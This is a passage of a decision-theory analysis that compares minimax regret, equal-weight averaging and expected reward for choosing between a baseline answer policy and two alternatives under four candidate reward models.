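The minimax-regret policy has a regret of 25/11, or about 2.27, under all four reward models. No policy can have a lower maximum regret. Under the mixture with weights of 5/11, 1/11, 1/11 and 4/11, all three answers have an average regret of 25/11, so every policy does too, and a policy's maximum regret can't be below its average.

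This policy is hard to recommend here because it loses under three of the four candidates and its average gain is lower than the baseline's. It gives L so often because L could gain 4 under R1, and missing that gain would be the largest regret of keeping M. The policy also depends on options that the developer may not want. If L were unavailable, minimax regret would give S with probability 2/3 instead of 1/11, even though S and M would be unchanged.

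Choosing by the equal-weight average is better if the four reward models are equally likely to be right. But that is a strong assumption, and the result depends on which models are in the ensemble. If the developer trained two more copies of R1, the policy with the highest average would be L, which loses 4 under R4. Adding copies of R1 doesn't affect the unanimity requirement or minimax regret.

Expected reward can also favour the baseline, but only within a narrow range of probabilities. If R1 and R4 are the only candidates that could be right, M has the highest expected reward when R1's probability is between 1/3 and 1/2. If the developer instead gives R1 some probability and splits the rest equally among the other three candidates, M never has the highest expected reward. S is best while R1's probability is below about 43%, and L is best above that. A developer who keeps M therefore relies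 either on a fairly specific view of the probabilities or on the belief that a loss matters far more than a missed gain.

They may also be waiting for better evidence, such as a reliable answer on whether people prefer S to M, which would end the collapse either way. If that takes a week, keeping M until then gives up at most 4 per prompt under R1 and at most 2 under any other candidate, and it avoids losing 1 under R1 by switching to S too early. This reason for keeping the baseline weakens the longer the question goes unasked.
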